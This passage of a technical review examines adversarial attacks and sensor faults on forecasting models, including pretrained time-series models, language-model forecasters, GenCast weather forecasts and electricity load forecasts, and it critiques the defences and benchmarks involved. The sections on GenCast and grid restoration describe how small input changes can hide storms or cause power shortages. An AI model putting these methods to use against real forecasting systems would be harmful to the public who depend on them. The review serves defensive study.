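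Liu and colleagues extend smoothing to d series at once. They prove that, for any input change, the probability that all outcomes stay below a given set of levels shifts by at most √d/σ times the size of that change. With ten series, this limit exceeds 1 once the input change is larger than about a third of σ, so it no longer rules anything out. Yoon and colleagues' argument would replace √d with 0.4, regardless of the number of series.

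All these certificates limit how far an attacker can move a forecast, not how wrong the forecast can be. If a forecast made from the true history has an average absolute error of 3 and an attacker can move it by at most 1, the average absolute error under attack is at most 4.

### Smoothing and noisy training in experiments

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts each series separately by drawing possible futures. The attacker tried to distort the last step of the forecast. The budget limited the square root of the sum of squared percentage changes. At a limit of 100%, an attacker can double one reading or change each of 96 readings by about 10%. The table gives the total absolute error as a share of the total of the true values, averaged over ten training runs:

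| Data | Attack limit | No defence | Smoothing | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| | 100% | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4 competition, daily series | 0 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| | 100% | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| | 100% | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
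| Electricity | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| | 100% | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Smoothing alone lowered the error under attack by 9% to 13% on three datasets and hardly at all on electricity, where Yoon and colleagues used less noise. On clean traffic data it raised the error by 25%. Training with noise did better than smoothing alone under attack on every dataset and slightly improved these forecasts on clean data, but it gives no certificate.

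Noisy training did less well in other results. For forecasts one step ahead on the M4 data, it raised the error on clean data from 0.018 to 0.027. When the attack limit rose to 140%, its error on the last step was 0.493, compared with 0.442 for the undefended network and 0.392 for smoothing.

Yoon and colleagues also tested how far a single false reading moves forecasts. In this version of smoothing, they added noise only to values after the original history. On exchange rates, a reading twice the true value moved later forecasts by 15.0% without a defence, 10.1% with smoothing and 3.6% with noise in training. But when the new reading was correct, smoothing increased the movement from 0.3% to 2.4%. The test also treats all movement as bad, even though a forecast that barely moved would be wrong if the exchange rate had really doubled.

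### Training against an attacker who avoids detection

Anand and Pappas let the attacker change the readings in any way that does not trigger an attack detector, instead of setting the usual limit on the size of the changes. They used Spacetime, a neural network built from linear equations that update a hidden state, much as in a Kalman filter. It forecast 12 hours of one customer's electricity use from the previous 84.

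Their main detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each window and tries to rebuild it. It raised an alarm when the rebuilding error exceeded a threshold, which allowed four or five false alarms a month. They first trained Spacetime on clean data. They then attacked it by altering its input histories with gradient steps that stopped at the threshold, and trained it further on the altered histories paired with the true outcomes.

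The detector-based method reportedly produces a model up to 10% more robust than adversarial training with an ordinary size limit. This figure comes from dividing the error under attack by the size of the attack, which gives 0.35 for the detector-based method and 0.39 for the ordinary one. The detector-based method had the higher error, at 225 against 154, because the attacks that stayed below the alarm threshold were larger.

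Dividing by attack size also favours a model that faced a larger attack, because part of the error exists without any attack. Subtracting the clean error of about 46 first changes the ratios to 0.28 and 0.27, and the advantage disappears. This correction is crude because the two parts of the error do not simply add up, but it shows that the 10% is weak evidence.

Three other datasets allow a direct comparison with the model before adversarial training. The figures are mean absolute errors:

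| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The extra training reduced the error under attack by between 3% and 16%. On river flow, the error fell because the model forecast better in general. The attack itself added more error after the training (2.7) than before it (1.4). The model became clearly more resistant only on the traffic data, where its error on clean data rose by 6%.

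### Detecting and repairing altered readings

Some developers cannot retrain their forecaster, for example because another company owns it. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the forecaster unchanged. The defence checks each window of 256 hourly electricity readings and repairs the suspicious ones.

Since the true future is unknown when a window arrives, the detector has the forecaster predict the window's later readings from its earlier ones and compares the predictions with the recorded values. Six small models each examine one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the errors in these predictions. A seventh combines their scores and accepts or rejects the window. Shi and colleagues trained all seven together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

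The repair step uses a wavelet transform to separate slow movements in a series from fast ones, then shrinks the fast ones. To decide how much to shrink them, it finds a similar window in the same customer's clean history. If no past window is similar enough, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast.

Shi and colleagues tested how well their method detects two kinds of altered data on three electricity datasets. One kind came from an attack that only queries the forecaster, the other from a generator of realistic anomalies. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best version of their method scored between 0.92 and 1.00. A commercial detector scored between 0.15 and 0.32, but that is a weak baseline, because flagging every window scores 0.67 when half the windows are altered, as in the customer-level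 electricity test set.

In a fairer comparison, several methods combined the same evidence. Reinforcement learning scored 0.965 and an ordinary supervised network scored 0.951, so most of the performance came from the choice of evidence.

The best method found 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean windows. Those rates are good in a test with many attacks but less so in ordinary operation, where attacks are rarer. If an attacker altered one window in 1,000, only about 4% of alarms would be real, and the system would mostly repair correct data.

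The repair results also depend on the measure. Repair cut the squared distance between the altered and true readings by 35% to 83%. But on the two regional datasets, the squared distance between the repaired and true readings was still 1.6 to 1.9 times that of a flat line at the true average. The improvement in forecasts varied by model. On US regional data under the query attack, repair halved the distance from the clean forecast for one pretrained model but reduced it by only 10% for another.

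In a comparison on actual alarms, adapting the repair to each window reduced the distortion by 62%, compared with 43% for a fixed wavelet filter and 36% for a Kalman smoother. The adaptive repair made the forecast noticeably worse in 2% of cases, compared with 8% for the wavelet filter and 11% for the Kalman smoother. On rare events, its reduction in distortion fell to 29% and its share of harmful repairs rose to almost 10%. Past data contain few windows that resemble a rare event, so this defence is weakest when demand is unusual and an operator most needs a good forecast.

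Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. The industry standard that Shi and colleagues use allows 16 milliseconds, including the time to send the message.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Shi and colleagues raise this objection to adversarial training, which can overfit to the attacks used in training. The objection also applies to their own detector, because the same two methods produced the altered windows for both training and testing.

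Some defences defeat a test without making the forecaster safer. Suppose a developer rounds every reading to the nearest whole number. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack fails. But an attacker can still change the rounded value by 1 by moving a reading from 0.49 to 0.51.

Anand and Pappas show how a test can be too weak. They compared a gradient attack with one that needs no access to the model, only the readings, the true outcomes and the detector's threshold. When the gradient steps were small, the attack without access caused at least 33% more error. On US births, it raised the error from 379.1 to 922.4, while the gradient attack raised it only to 379.5. A developer who had tested only with small gradient steps would have judged the model almost immune. Someone with full access can also carry out the simpler attack, so the gradient attack was far from the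 worst case.

Adaptive testing is meant to avoid such mistakes. The tester assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and designs attacks to defeat it. An attack on a detector should maximise forecast error while keeping the detector's score low. An attack on smoothing should average over the noise, as Yoon and colleagues did by attacking the smoothed forecasts themselves. The tester should also include attacks that use no gradients, and check that attacks do more harm with larger budgets and more steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested their defence against poisoning in this way, and it was less effective but still worked. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their detector works, but neither of their attacks is designed to evade it.

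Even a good adaptive test finds only some of the possible attacks, so it sets a lower limit on the worst harm, while a certificate sets an upper limit. For the autoregressive series with smoothing noise of 1, an attack can move the forecast by 0.8 per unit, and the certificate proves that the forecast cannot move by more than 1.28.

A certificate is useful only if the changes to the input are small. If a failed sensor reports 60 instead of 10, a limit of 1.28 per unit of input change still allows the forecast to move by 64. Clipping the errors in exponential smoothing instead limits the effect of one huge error but lets many small changes through.

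### Guarantees, costs and retraining

The table compares the defences, using the examples and experiments above for the effect on clean data:

| Defence | Guarantee | Effect on clean error | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised linear regression | Exact worst case within the budget | 8% higher in the autoregressive example | Yes |
| Adversarial training of a network | None | From 24% lower (electricity) to 42% higher (Wikipedia) in the tests of Liu and colleagues | Yes |
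| Noise in training | None | From 47% lower (Wikipedia) to more than 50% higher (exchange rates, one step ahead) | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Limit on movement, not on error | Little change to 25% higher for the last forecast step, and almost double for exchange rates one step ahead | No |
| Detection and repair | None | Depends on false alarms, which affected 2.2% of clean windows | Only the detector |

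Smoothing is the only defence in the table that adds a certificate to a neural network someone else has trained. It requires little extra computation for a model such as DeepAR, which already draws 100 futures for each forecast, but a model that normally runs once would have to run 100 times.

Combining noise in training with smoothing often worked better under strong attacks than using either alone. Adding a detector complicates the guarantee because its repairs change the forecaster's input, and a smoothing certificate covers changes to the repaired window. If a small change to the original readings can turn an accepted window into a rejected one, the repair may alter the input by much more than the attacker did, and the certificate no longer limits the effect of the attack.

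## How pretrained forecasting models hold up

Users of a pretrained forecasting model often cannot retrain it with the defences in the last section, so they depend on whatever robustness it already has. A model can withstand faults well and attacks badly, or the reverse, because an attacker looks for the changes that do most harm to one particular model, while a stuck sensor sends the same false readings to every model.

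### Attacks on six pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues, whose threat model appeared in the first section, attacked six pretrained models on eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, solar power and US births. Each model took 128 past values as input.

The white-box attack was projected gradient descent with 300 steps. The main black-box attack changed the history along one randomly chosen direction at a time and kept each change that moved the forecast further from the clean-data forecast. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort readings into discrete bins, so the gradient attack does not work on them.

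The study measures harm by the relative error deviation:

(error under attack − clean error) / clean error

The error is the total absolute error divided by the total size of the true values. A deviation of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and 1 means that it doubled the error. The table gives the lowest and highest values over the eight datasets:

| Model | Gradient attack | Black-box attack |
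|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM did far worse than the others under the gradient attack. On solar data its clean error was 0.36, so a deviation of 48.8 means an error of about 18 times the total power produced. A check that rejects forecasts outside the range of past values would catch an error of that size. UniTS resisted the black-box attack best. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks at once, but they did not test that explanation.

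All six models are pretrained, so the study cannot show whether pretraining makes a model more or less vulnerable than training it for one task.

### How small the changes were

The figures in the table come from fairly large changes to the data, although Zhang and colleagues write that even minimal changes can alter forecasts severely. Each figure is an average over 16 attack budgets, which let the attacker change the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the readings, each by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the history. Even the smallest budget lets the attacker change the last 32 of the 128 readings.

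If the history has a variance of 1, the largest budget lets the attacker move every reading by up to one standard deviation. About 68% of normally distributed readings lie within one standard deviation of their mean, so the attacker could set those readings to the mean.

Because the variance is in squared units, this limit depends on the units of the data, as a percentage limit does. For temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the largest budget allows changes of 25 °C, but if the same readings are in Fahrenheit, it allows changes equivalent to 45 °C. Standardising each history first would avoid this problem.

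The targeted attacks had mixed results, measured by how much of the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target they removed. On TimesFM, the gradient attack removed 58% to 80% of that distance when the target changed the whole forecast, for example by reversing or doubling it, and 27% to 47% when the target changed only part of the forecast. On TimeMoE and UniTS, attempts to change only part of the forecast moved it further from the target.

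### Why TimeMoE may be less stable than it looks

TimeMoE resisted the gradient attack well, but the black-box attack did 1.6 to 10 times as much harm on each of the eight datasets.

A likely reason is that TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. For example, the router might send inputs whose last reading is below 5 to a subnetwork that always forecasts 3, and all other inputs to one that always forecasts 10. At a reading of 4.8 the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient attack which way to change the input. Yet raising the reading by 0.2 moves the forecast by 7. An attack that tests changes to the input and compares the resulting forecasts can find this jump.

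The results of the targeted attacks fit this explanation. When the target was half the model's original forecast, the gradient attack moved TimeMoE's forecast 13% further from the target, while the black-box attack moved it 60% closer. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the router disrupts the gradients, but still list this kind of design among those that may improve robustness. An adaptive attack that accounts for the router would be a better test. Anand and Pappas likewise found that a weak gradient attack can make a vulnerable forecaster look stable.

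### Context length and model size

Longer histories made forecasts more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to attack. In one comparison, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under the gradient attack more than sevenfold. The attacker could change half of the readings in both cases, so the number of altered readings rose from 64 to 256. The result does not show that a longer history makes forecasts more vulnerable when the attacker can change only a fixed number of readings.

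Larger models were generally more vulnerable to the gradient attack than smaller ones of the same family. In the TimesFM family, however, the 500-million-parameter version degraded less than the 200-million one. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the larger version was less accurate to begin with, so the same added error was smaller in relative terms. Model size had no consistent effect under the black-box attack. The evidence on size is limited because the families that can be attacked using gradients come in only two or three sizes each.

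### Language models as forecasters

Some developers forecast with language models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked three kinds of large model:

- **LLMTime** writes the series as text and asks a general language model to continue it. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral.
- **Time-LLM** converts the series into inputs for a language model, here GPT-2, after some training on the dataset.
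- **TimeGPT** is pretrained on time series instead of text.

For comparison, they also attacked iTransformer and TimesNet, two neural networks trained on each dataset. All the models read 96 values and forecast the next 48. The attacker could only query the model and could change each reading by at most 2% of the dataset's mean. The attack aimed to make the forecast resemble random noise. The table gives mean squared errors on two of the five datasets, with random noise of the same intensity for comparison:

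| Model | Traffic, clean | Traffic, noise | Traffic, attack | Exchange rates, clean | Exchange rates, noise | Exchange rates, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime, GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| LLMTime, Mistral | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| Time-LLM | 0.995 | 1.123 | 1.161 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| TimeGPT | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
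| iTransformer | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| TimesNet | 1.095 | 1.103 | 1.155 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

On traffic data, the attack raised the GPT-4 forecaster's error by 76%, while noise raised it by 10%. The forecaster had the lowest error on the clean data, but under attack it did worse than both networks trained on the dataset.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on large models are generally less resilient than the two trained networks. This conclusion fits the language models better than TimeGPT, whose error more than doubled on exchange rates but rose by only 2% on electrical transformer data (from 0.059 to 0.060) and 1% on traffic data. The researchers also describe the attack as more damaging than noise for every model and dataset, but noise did slightly more harm in four of the 40 comparisons.

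The attack is weak. It adds a small random signal to the history, divides the resulting change in loss by the signal's value at each reading, and keeps only the signs. Because the change in loss is a single number, the formula as written produces signs that either all match those of the random signal or are all opposite to them, so the attacker is choosing between a random pattern and its negative. A stronger attack could well do more damage. The results also include no measure of spread, and the language models are several generations old.

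Changes within a limit of 2% of the mean can also be easy to notice. If a currency usually moves by 0.5% a day, a 2% change is four times the usual daily movement.

### Structural faults

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity, transformer and weather readings. Three of them, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, were pretrained. The other 18 ranged from simple statistical rules to neural networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained on each dataset. Each forecaster read 336 values and predicted the next 96, once from the correct history and once from a history with one of four faults:

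- **Time-warped shock:** a spike, burst or brief shift in the readings, displaced in time.
- **Dependency fracture:** a shared event affects several series, but their responses no longer have the usual timing, size or direction.
- **Regime change with missing readings:** the history moves to a new trend, seasonal pattern and volatility, and readings go missing around the change.
- **Cascading failure:** errors at one sensor spread to related series and then cause gaps in them.

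Each fault had five levels of severity, and the benchmark placed it in a part of the history that mattered most for the forecast. The table shows eight of the 21 forecasters. The rank in the last column is by median relative degradation, and 1 is the most robust:

| Forecaster | Clean squared error (rank) | Error with faults | Average ratio | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
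| Chronos | 0.613 (11) | 165.6 | 512 | 17 |
| Moirai | 0.682 (13) | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 (20) | 24.3 | 23 | 5 |
| LSTM | 0.733 (14) | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 (21) | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |

The three pretrained models had the highest errors and the highest ratios under faults, which supports Zhao and colleagues' description of them as the most fragile. The paper also describes them as the most accurate on clean data, but only TimesFM was near the top there by squared error.

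Almost all of this harm came from regime changes and cascading failures. Regime changes raised TimesFM's error by a median of 87,000%. Time-warped shocks raised the pretrained models' errors by a median of only 2% to 8%, compared with 11% for iTransformer, and dependency fractures raised the pretrained models' errors by at most 1%.

Increases that large require extreme inputs. Squared error rose by 128 even for the rule that repeats the last value, which has no parameters to corrupt. The last readings in the two severe faults were typically off by about 16 standard deviations, assuming that those faults caused nearly all of the increase and that the data are standardised, as the clean errors suggest. The increases for the pretrained models were only 19% to 29% larger than for this rule. A simple range check would have flagged many of these histories.

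The benchmark also treats every change in the history as false. After a simulated regime change, it scores forecasts against a future that still follows the old regime, so a forecaster that adapts to the new one does badly. An LSTM computes its forecast from values that always lie between −1 and 1, so enormous readings move the forecast little more than large ones do. This helps the LSTM in the benchmark but would stop it from following a real change of the same size.

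Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fail because they rely on patterns learned in pretraining, such as regular cycles. Another possible reason is that these models rescale each history before forecasting and then undo the rescaling, so a false shift in the history's level carries over into the forecast. The next benchmark provides some evidence for this.

### Sensor faults

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, used milder faults. Their eight types include drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, noise, single spikes, stuck sensors and gaps of up to half the history. The forecasts covered air quality in Beijing, the output of a wind turbine, transformer readings and road traffic. Chronos-2 was the only pretrained model. The table compares it with five models trained on each dataset, using the fault that did each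 model the most harm:

| Data | Clean error: Chronos-2 | Clean error: trained | Ratio: Chronos-2 | Ratio: trained | Error with fault: Chronos-2 | Error with fault: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.349 | 0.281–0.359 | 1.23 | 1.15–1.63 | 0.429 | 0.352–0.536 |
| Wind turbine | 0.401 | 0.336–0.354 | 1.16 | 1.06–1.26 | 0.466 | 0.368–0.443 |
| Transformer | 0.496 | 0.431–0.664 | 1.45 | 1.06–1.31 | 0.718 | 0.548–0.707 |
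| Traffic | 0.602 | 0.453–0.726 | 1.91 | 1.18–1.68 | 1.150 | 0.728–0.932 |

Chronos-2 had the highest ratio on transformer and traffic data, but the second lowest on the other two datasets. On those two, its error on clean data was about the same as, or worse than, the error from repeating the last value.

In both benchmarks, accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. Both also include the transformer dataset, on which pretrained models had the highest ratios of faulty to clean error and recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and GRU, had the lowest. But the size of the effect differed greatly. On this dataset, Chronos had 371 times its clean error in *TS-Fault*, while its successor, Chronos-2, had 1.45 times its clean error in the sensor-fault benchmark. The milder faults in the sensor-fault benchmark are probably closer to everyday instrument trouble, although Windmann and colleagues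 caution that their tests do not estimate how often each fault occurs in practice.

Windmann and colleagues also modified four of the trained models to rescale each history. On average, this lowered their clean error on transformer and traffic data but made the worst fault more harmful on all four datasets, in both relative and absolute terms, in each of three training runs. Rescaling may explain part of the pretrained models' weakness under faults. It does not explain the attack results, because UniTS and TimesFM rescale their inputs in the same way but responded very differently to attacks.

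Random variation between training runs can matter as much as the choice of model. PatchTST, one of the trained networks, had ratios of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 in three training runs on air-quality data, although its error on clean data hardly changed.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of pretraining. The pretrained models differ from the others in architecture and size, and they were not fine-tuned on the test datasets. Some models' pretraining data may also have included the test data, which would lower their clean errors and raise their ratios. A better comparison would test the same network with and without pretraining.

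### Relative and absolute errors

Ratios penalise accurate models. If a false reading shifts a forecast by d, and the shift is unrelated to the forecast's ordinary error, the mean squared error rises by d² however accurate the model was. The ratio is then

1 + d²/clean error

A shift of 2 raises a clean error of 1 to 5, a ratio of 5, and a clean error of 4 to 8, a ratio of 2. The model with the higher ratio is still more accurate under the fault. Similarly, in *TS-Fault*, faults raised the errors of N-BEATS and FEDformer by about the same amount (21 and 23), but their average ratios were 55 and 23.

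The main finding of *TS-Fault*, a rank correlation of −0.544 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, depends on how robustness is measured. Zhao and colleagues use relative degradation, which favours models with high errors on clean data. Ranking the same 21 forecasters by the absolute increase in their errors gives a correlation of about 0.04. By that measure, accuracy on clean data gives almost no information about whether a model is robust or fragile.

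The median is also an odd way to summarize these results, because half of the test conditions used the two faults that did little harm. The median therefore falls near the boundary between mild and severe cases. As a result, the rule that repeats the last value ranked fourth for robustness even though faults multiplied its error by about 100.

In *TS-Fault*, the pretrained models had the three largest increases in error, in both relative and absolute terms. On the wind turbine, Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio, but its error under faults was higher than that of all five trained models.

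In the attack study, the model that looks worst depends on whether error is measured in relative or absolute terms. Under the black-box attack, TimesFM had the highest relative error on all eight datasets, but converting these figures to absolute errors gives TabPFN-TS the highest error on five. However, the reported errors of TabPFN-TS on clean data may be too high, because the published table gives it identical mean absolute and root-mean-square errors on every dataset, which is possible only if all its errors are the same size. A correction based on the other models' figures would leave TabPFN-TS with the highest error on about four datasets. Under the gradient attack, TimesFM had by far the highest error of the four models tested on both measures.

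A user choosing between forecasters needs the absolute errors and an estimate of how often faults occur. In *TS-Fault*, TimesFM's error rises from 0.516 on clean data to 162.7 with faults, while the LSTM's rises from 0.733 to 0.78. TimesFM therefore has the lower average error only if fewer than about one forecast in 750 uses a history with such faults.

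## What it takes to mislead a forecasting system in use

Researchers usually test an attack by writing false values directly into a model's input. Concluding from such a test that a working system is in danger requires four premises:

1. The attacker can alter enough of the inputs.
2. The altered inputs get through quality control.
3. The forecast moves as the attacker intends.
4. Someone makes a worse decision because of it.

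A single attack must meet all four conditions, and they conflict. Larger changes move the forecast further, but quality control catches them more easily. A change small enough to pass may move the forecast too little to affect any decision. Access is sometimes easy to get, as in the suspected tampering with a single thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport.

### How data assimilation dilutes a false reading

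A global weather model starts from values on a regular grid, but instruments are rarely at the grid points. Weather services therefore merge the observations with a short-range forecast made from earlier data. This process, called data assimilation, weights each source by its uncertainty, as the Kalman filter does.

Suppose the prior forecast for a grid point is 20 °C with an error variance of 1, and a nearby thermometer has an error variance of 4. The thermometer gets a weight of 0.2, so a false reading of 25 °C moves the merged value to 21 °C. If nine other thermometers of the same quality read 20 °C, the false reading moves the merged value only to about 20.4 °C.

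A persistent attacker can move the estimate further, because each merged value feeds into the next prior forecast. If the weights stay the same and the temperature carries over fully from one round to the next, an attacker who keeps adding 5 degrees to the only thermometer eventually raises the estimate by 5 degrees. With nine untampered thermometers nearby, the estimate settles only half a degree too high.

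Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck report in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) that satellites supply about 90% of the data that weather services assimilate, and that roughly 100 satellites contribute data to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Weather services check whether each observation agrees with its neighbours and with the best current estimate. These checks are designed to catch faults, and a small deliberate change can pass them.

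### False storms and hidden storms in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google model that forecasts the global weather in 12-hour steps. GenCast takes the two latest weather states on a global grid and produces the next one by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Running it several times gives a set of possible forecasts.

The attacker had full access to the model, which is realistic because Google has published it. The researchers picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They then tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there by altering the grid two days earlier. They counted a value as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of yearly maxima.

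The paper's summary describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, where the percentage refers to the size of the changes rather than the number of readings altered. In the experiment, the attacker could change values across the whole grid, but the standard deviation of the changes could be at most 0.25% of that of the background error, the usual gap between the prior forecast and the merged state. If that error is 1 °C for temperature, the changes are typically no larger than 0.0025 °C.

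| Target | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average shift at the 0.25% limit | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

These are averages over the sites, and the study does not give the share of attempts that succeeded. It does report that even the most resistant locations needed less noise than was permitted, averaged over the three targets.

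Such small changes are enough partly because the system has so many inputs. GenCast takes in more than 10 million values at once. By the √n rule for linear forecasters, coordinated changes could move its forecast about 3,200 times as far as random ones. GenCast is not linear, but the same effect should apply to small changes.

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide real extreme weather by altering the grid two and a half days before each of three past events peaked. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan (2020) had no rain in the target region, and the one for Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer showed landfall near New Orleans. The forecast for the 2006 European heatwave no longer showed the heat, but it put temperatures around the North Sea at 5 to 10 °C, low enough that a meteorologist would probably question them. All three attempts worked, but three selected cases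 are not enough to establish a success rate.

### What the GenCast experiment left out

The attack altered ERA5, a record of past weather that has already been through assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their limit on the changes is conservative, because an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error. That supports the overall size of the changes, but it does not show that someone who controls one satellite could produce the required pattern at every grid point, for every variable, while data from other instruments pull the estimate back towards the truth.

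Timing also makes the attack harder. The attack calculates its changes from the finished grid, which exists only after the satellite's readings have gone into it, so a real attacker would have to predict the grid well enough to design the changes beforehand. The weather service also issues new forecasts from new observations, so the attacker would have to keep going until somebody acted on a false one. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that a longer attack could spread smaller changes over more time.

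The detection test favoured the defender by assuming exact knowledge of the normal noise level, which nobody has. But it measured only the total variance, so it could not detect an unusual arrangement of small changes. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the test. The low detection rates therefore show that this statistic is a poor defence, but they do not show whether a test of spatial patterns would do better.

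Running a physics-based model alongside GenCast could expose some attacks. But a weather service that consults the second model only when GenCast predicts an extreme will miss the extremes that an attacker has hidden. A disagreement between the models would not prove an attack either, since GenCast sometimes predicts extremes earlier than physics-based models do.

### A weaker result for FourCastNet

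Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, tested another weather model, FourCastNet, also using ERA5 data and with full access to the model. They tried to make its next-day forecast resemble the weather of four days later. With no limit on the changes to the input, the forecast came closer to this target than to the true weather. Altering only the temperature near the ground worked about as well.

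An attack confined to a patch over South America changed the forecast there but did not reproduce the target temperatures. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes neighbouring areas and so dilutes local changes. An attacker who controls instruments in only one region would face the same obstacle.

The study describes its changes as smaller than random noise that hardly affects FourCastNet. It measures the temperature attack at 0.565 times the size of that noise and the regional attack at 0.105 times. But these ratios are averaged over all 20 variables and the whole globe, and each attack left most of those values unchanged. Among the values that did change, the ratios imply typical changes about 2.5 times as large as the noise for the temperature attack and 2 times for the regional attack. The evidence that an attack can be nearly invisible is therefore much weaker for FourCastNet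 than for GenCast. Arif and colleagues include assimilation in their diagram of the forecasting process but not in their experiments.

### From false temperatures to power shortages

Electricity studies go further because researchers can simulate how a grid operator would act on a false forecast. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts. Grid operators often get temperature forecasts from an outside service, which may be easier to attack than the operators' own meters.

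The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) but did not know the networks' parameters. Depending on the version of the attack, they trained a substitute network on historical data or queried the real one. The average error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

The simulated operator used the forecast to decide a day ahead which generators to run, with a reserve of 3%. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days over ten weeks. When the attacker pushed them up, the operator ran unnecessary generators, which on some days raised daily operating costs by about a fifth.

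The simulation makes shortages more likely than in practice. Its 3% reserve covers an ordinary error of 1.6% but not one of 9%, whatever the cause, and the operator could not start more generators during the day. It also did not compare temperatures with a second weather service, a simple check that might reveal a consistent gap of 2 °C. On the other hand, the model had only seven generators and ignored the limits of power lines, which could make a real grid harder to manage.

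### Restoring power after a blackout

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studied a grid with much less slack. After a blackout, an operator reconnects customers in stages and uses demand forecasts to estimate how much power each stage will need. The simulated network had 123 nodes and split into four microgrids, sections that can each run on their own generators.

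The attacker altered a few of the weather values used to forecast demand at seven nodes. Chao and colleagues then checked whether the resulting plan would work under the true demand. One microgrid recovered fully. In the other three, altering between four and eight weather values was enough to make a stage fail, leaving 1%, 22% and 81% of the demand without power.

The operator reconnected customers in the same order under the altered forecasts, but the plans failed because the generators could not adjust quickly enough to the difference between forecast and true demand. In the worst-hit microgrid, that difference was only 22 kW out of 2,844 kW, or 0.8%. An almost equal difference had been harmless at an earlier stage, when the generators had more room to adjust.

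A plan that fails because of a 0.8% error would often fail without an attacker, since even the national demand forecasts in the Swiss study had ordinary errors of about 1.6%. Chao and colleagues assume that forecasts are accurate unless someone attacks them. Their result is therefore better evidence of the need for larger reserves in restoration plans than of a special danger from attackers. Keeping more generating capacity free in the later stages would help against both ordinary errors and those caused by attacks.

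### A larger forecast error can do less harm

The cost of a forecast error depends on its pattern as well as its size and timing. Suppose a factory must run for two of the next four hours, and electricity will cost €40, €60, €80 and €100. With an accurate forecast, it runs in the first two hours and pays €100. If an attacker raises all four forecasts by €50, the factory makes the same choice and loses nothing. If the attacker instead reverses the order of the forecast prices, the average error is only €40, but the factory runs in the last two hours and pays €180.

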